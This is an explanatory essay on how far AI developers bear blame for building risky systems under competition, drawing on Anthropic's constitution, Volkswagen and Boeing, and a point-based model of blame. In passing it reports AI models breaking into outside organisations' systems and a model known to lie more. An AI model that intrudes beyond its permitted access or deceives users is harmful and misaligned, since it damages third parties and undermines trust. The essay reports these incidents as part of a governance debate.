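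*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* argues for judging AI companies by a fixed standard. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that opposes building AI far more capable than humans. It contends that Anthropic benefits because observers judge AI companies against one another, and that in a normal industry, a company that accepted a risk to billions of lives would not be praised for restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10% to 25%.

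If Anyone Builds It also argues that competition does not remove careless companies. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and flaws in Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to crashes that killed 346 people, yet both companies are still giants. If cutting corners helps a company compete, common practice in a competitive industry is a poor guide to safety. Defenders of a fixed standard add that higher standards are possible, as in financial auditing, where a firm that loses its reputation for honesty can lose its business.

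A fixed standard still has to specify what companies should do. Every developer could meet a standard such as "Check that a hacking test cannot reach real computers" next week. According to the website, nobody can safely build superhuman AI with anything like present methods, so the only precaution that meets its standard is not to build it. A company that rejects this conclusion would get little guidance from that standard on which safeguard to add next.

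Some critics go further and would blame every company that builds such systems. They argue that if several people plan to kill Bob, it is still wrong for one of them to kill him first using a method slightly less likely to succeed. Likewise, a careful developer may not join a race that could kill everyone merely because others are racing. Bob may die even if one of the plotters holds back, because the others remain. This weakens the usual objection that one killer's restraint would save Bob, whereas one developer's restraint may not prevent the dangerous system. The critics also deny that the outcome is inevitable, since governments could ban the largest training runs.

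The murder example is less convincing if the careful developer makes its rivals safer by taking part, but the developer would need evidence of this, as would the sixth company in the race. Some of the critics reply that certain acts are wrong even when a calculation seems to favour them, partly because people calculate badly when they stand to gain.

If critics blame all builders equally, a careful company gains almost nothing from its care, as with the equal shares in the worked model. They can avoid this by blaming companies separately for deciding to build and for how they build. Suppose they give every builder 10 points of blame, plus one for each missing safeguard. A company that lacks two safeguards gets 12 points and one that lacks eight gets 18. Both are blamed for building, but each can remove a point by adding a safeguard.

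### A careful company as proof of what is possible

If one developer finds a way to build AI safely and still makes money, its rivals can no longer claim that doing so is impossible or ruinous. Hand reasoned similarly about the tugs with radios. Anthropic's purchase of printed books makes it harder for other developers to argue that they had to use pirated ones. Its review of old tests shows that companies can look for hidden intrusions before anyone complains.

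This argument gives critics a reason to praise the careful company and blame the others more, but only if people learn what that company did. Developers may keep a valuable safety technique secret from their competitors. Customers may not reward the technique, and one participant in the debate admitted switching to a more capable model despite knowing it lied more. Rivals can also say that only a rich company can afford the precaution, although that excuse would be absurd coming from Google.

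Rivals also do not always follow a careful company's example. When Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, it encouraged other developers to conduct similar reviews. Google already knew, or was about to learn, what Gemini had done. Anthropic's example made Google easier to blame, but Google still said nothing until September.

Some people argue that a leading developer would have a much greater effect by closing down, because the public would take the danger more seriously if a company gave up billions of dollars over it. Others expect rivals to hire the staff and carry on. No leading developer has tried this, so there isn't much evidence for either prediction.

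### Anthropic's account of its own responsibility

Anthropic addresses the question in its constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that sets out the character and values it wants its models to have. It writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It describes its strategy as a bet that it is better to take part and try to influence the technology than to stay out. As a result, its efforts to do right by Claude and by the world take place in a "non-ideal environment" of competition, limited time and immature science, but the company says it takes "full responsibility" for its actions regardless.

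Anthropic's bet is a justification for building AI. Like the claim of Gardner's arms dealer to be keeping worse people out of the market, it succeeds only if it is true and is the company's real reason. Anthropic could easily have used its remarks about competition as an excuse, but it declines to use them to reduce its responsibility. Even so, readers may be more lenient after hearing how difficult its position is. The competitor clauses in its safety policy also let competitive pressure affect what it does.

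Accepting full responsibility takes little effort unless the company also does something for the people it has harmed. In July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations that its models had broken into and was working with them to repair the damage. By the time of its later assessment, it had notified everyone affected.
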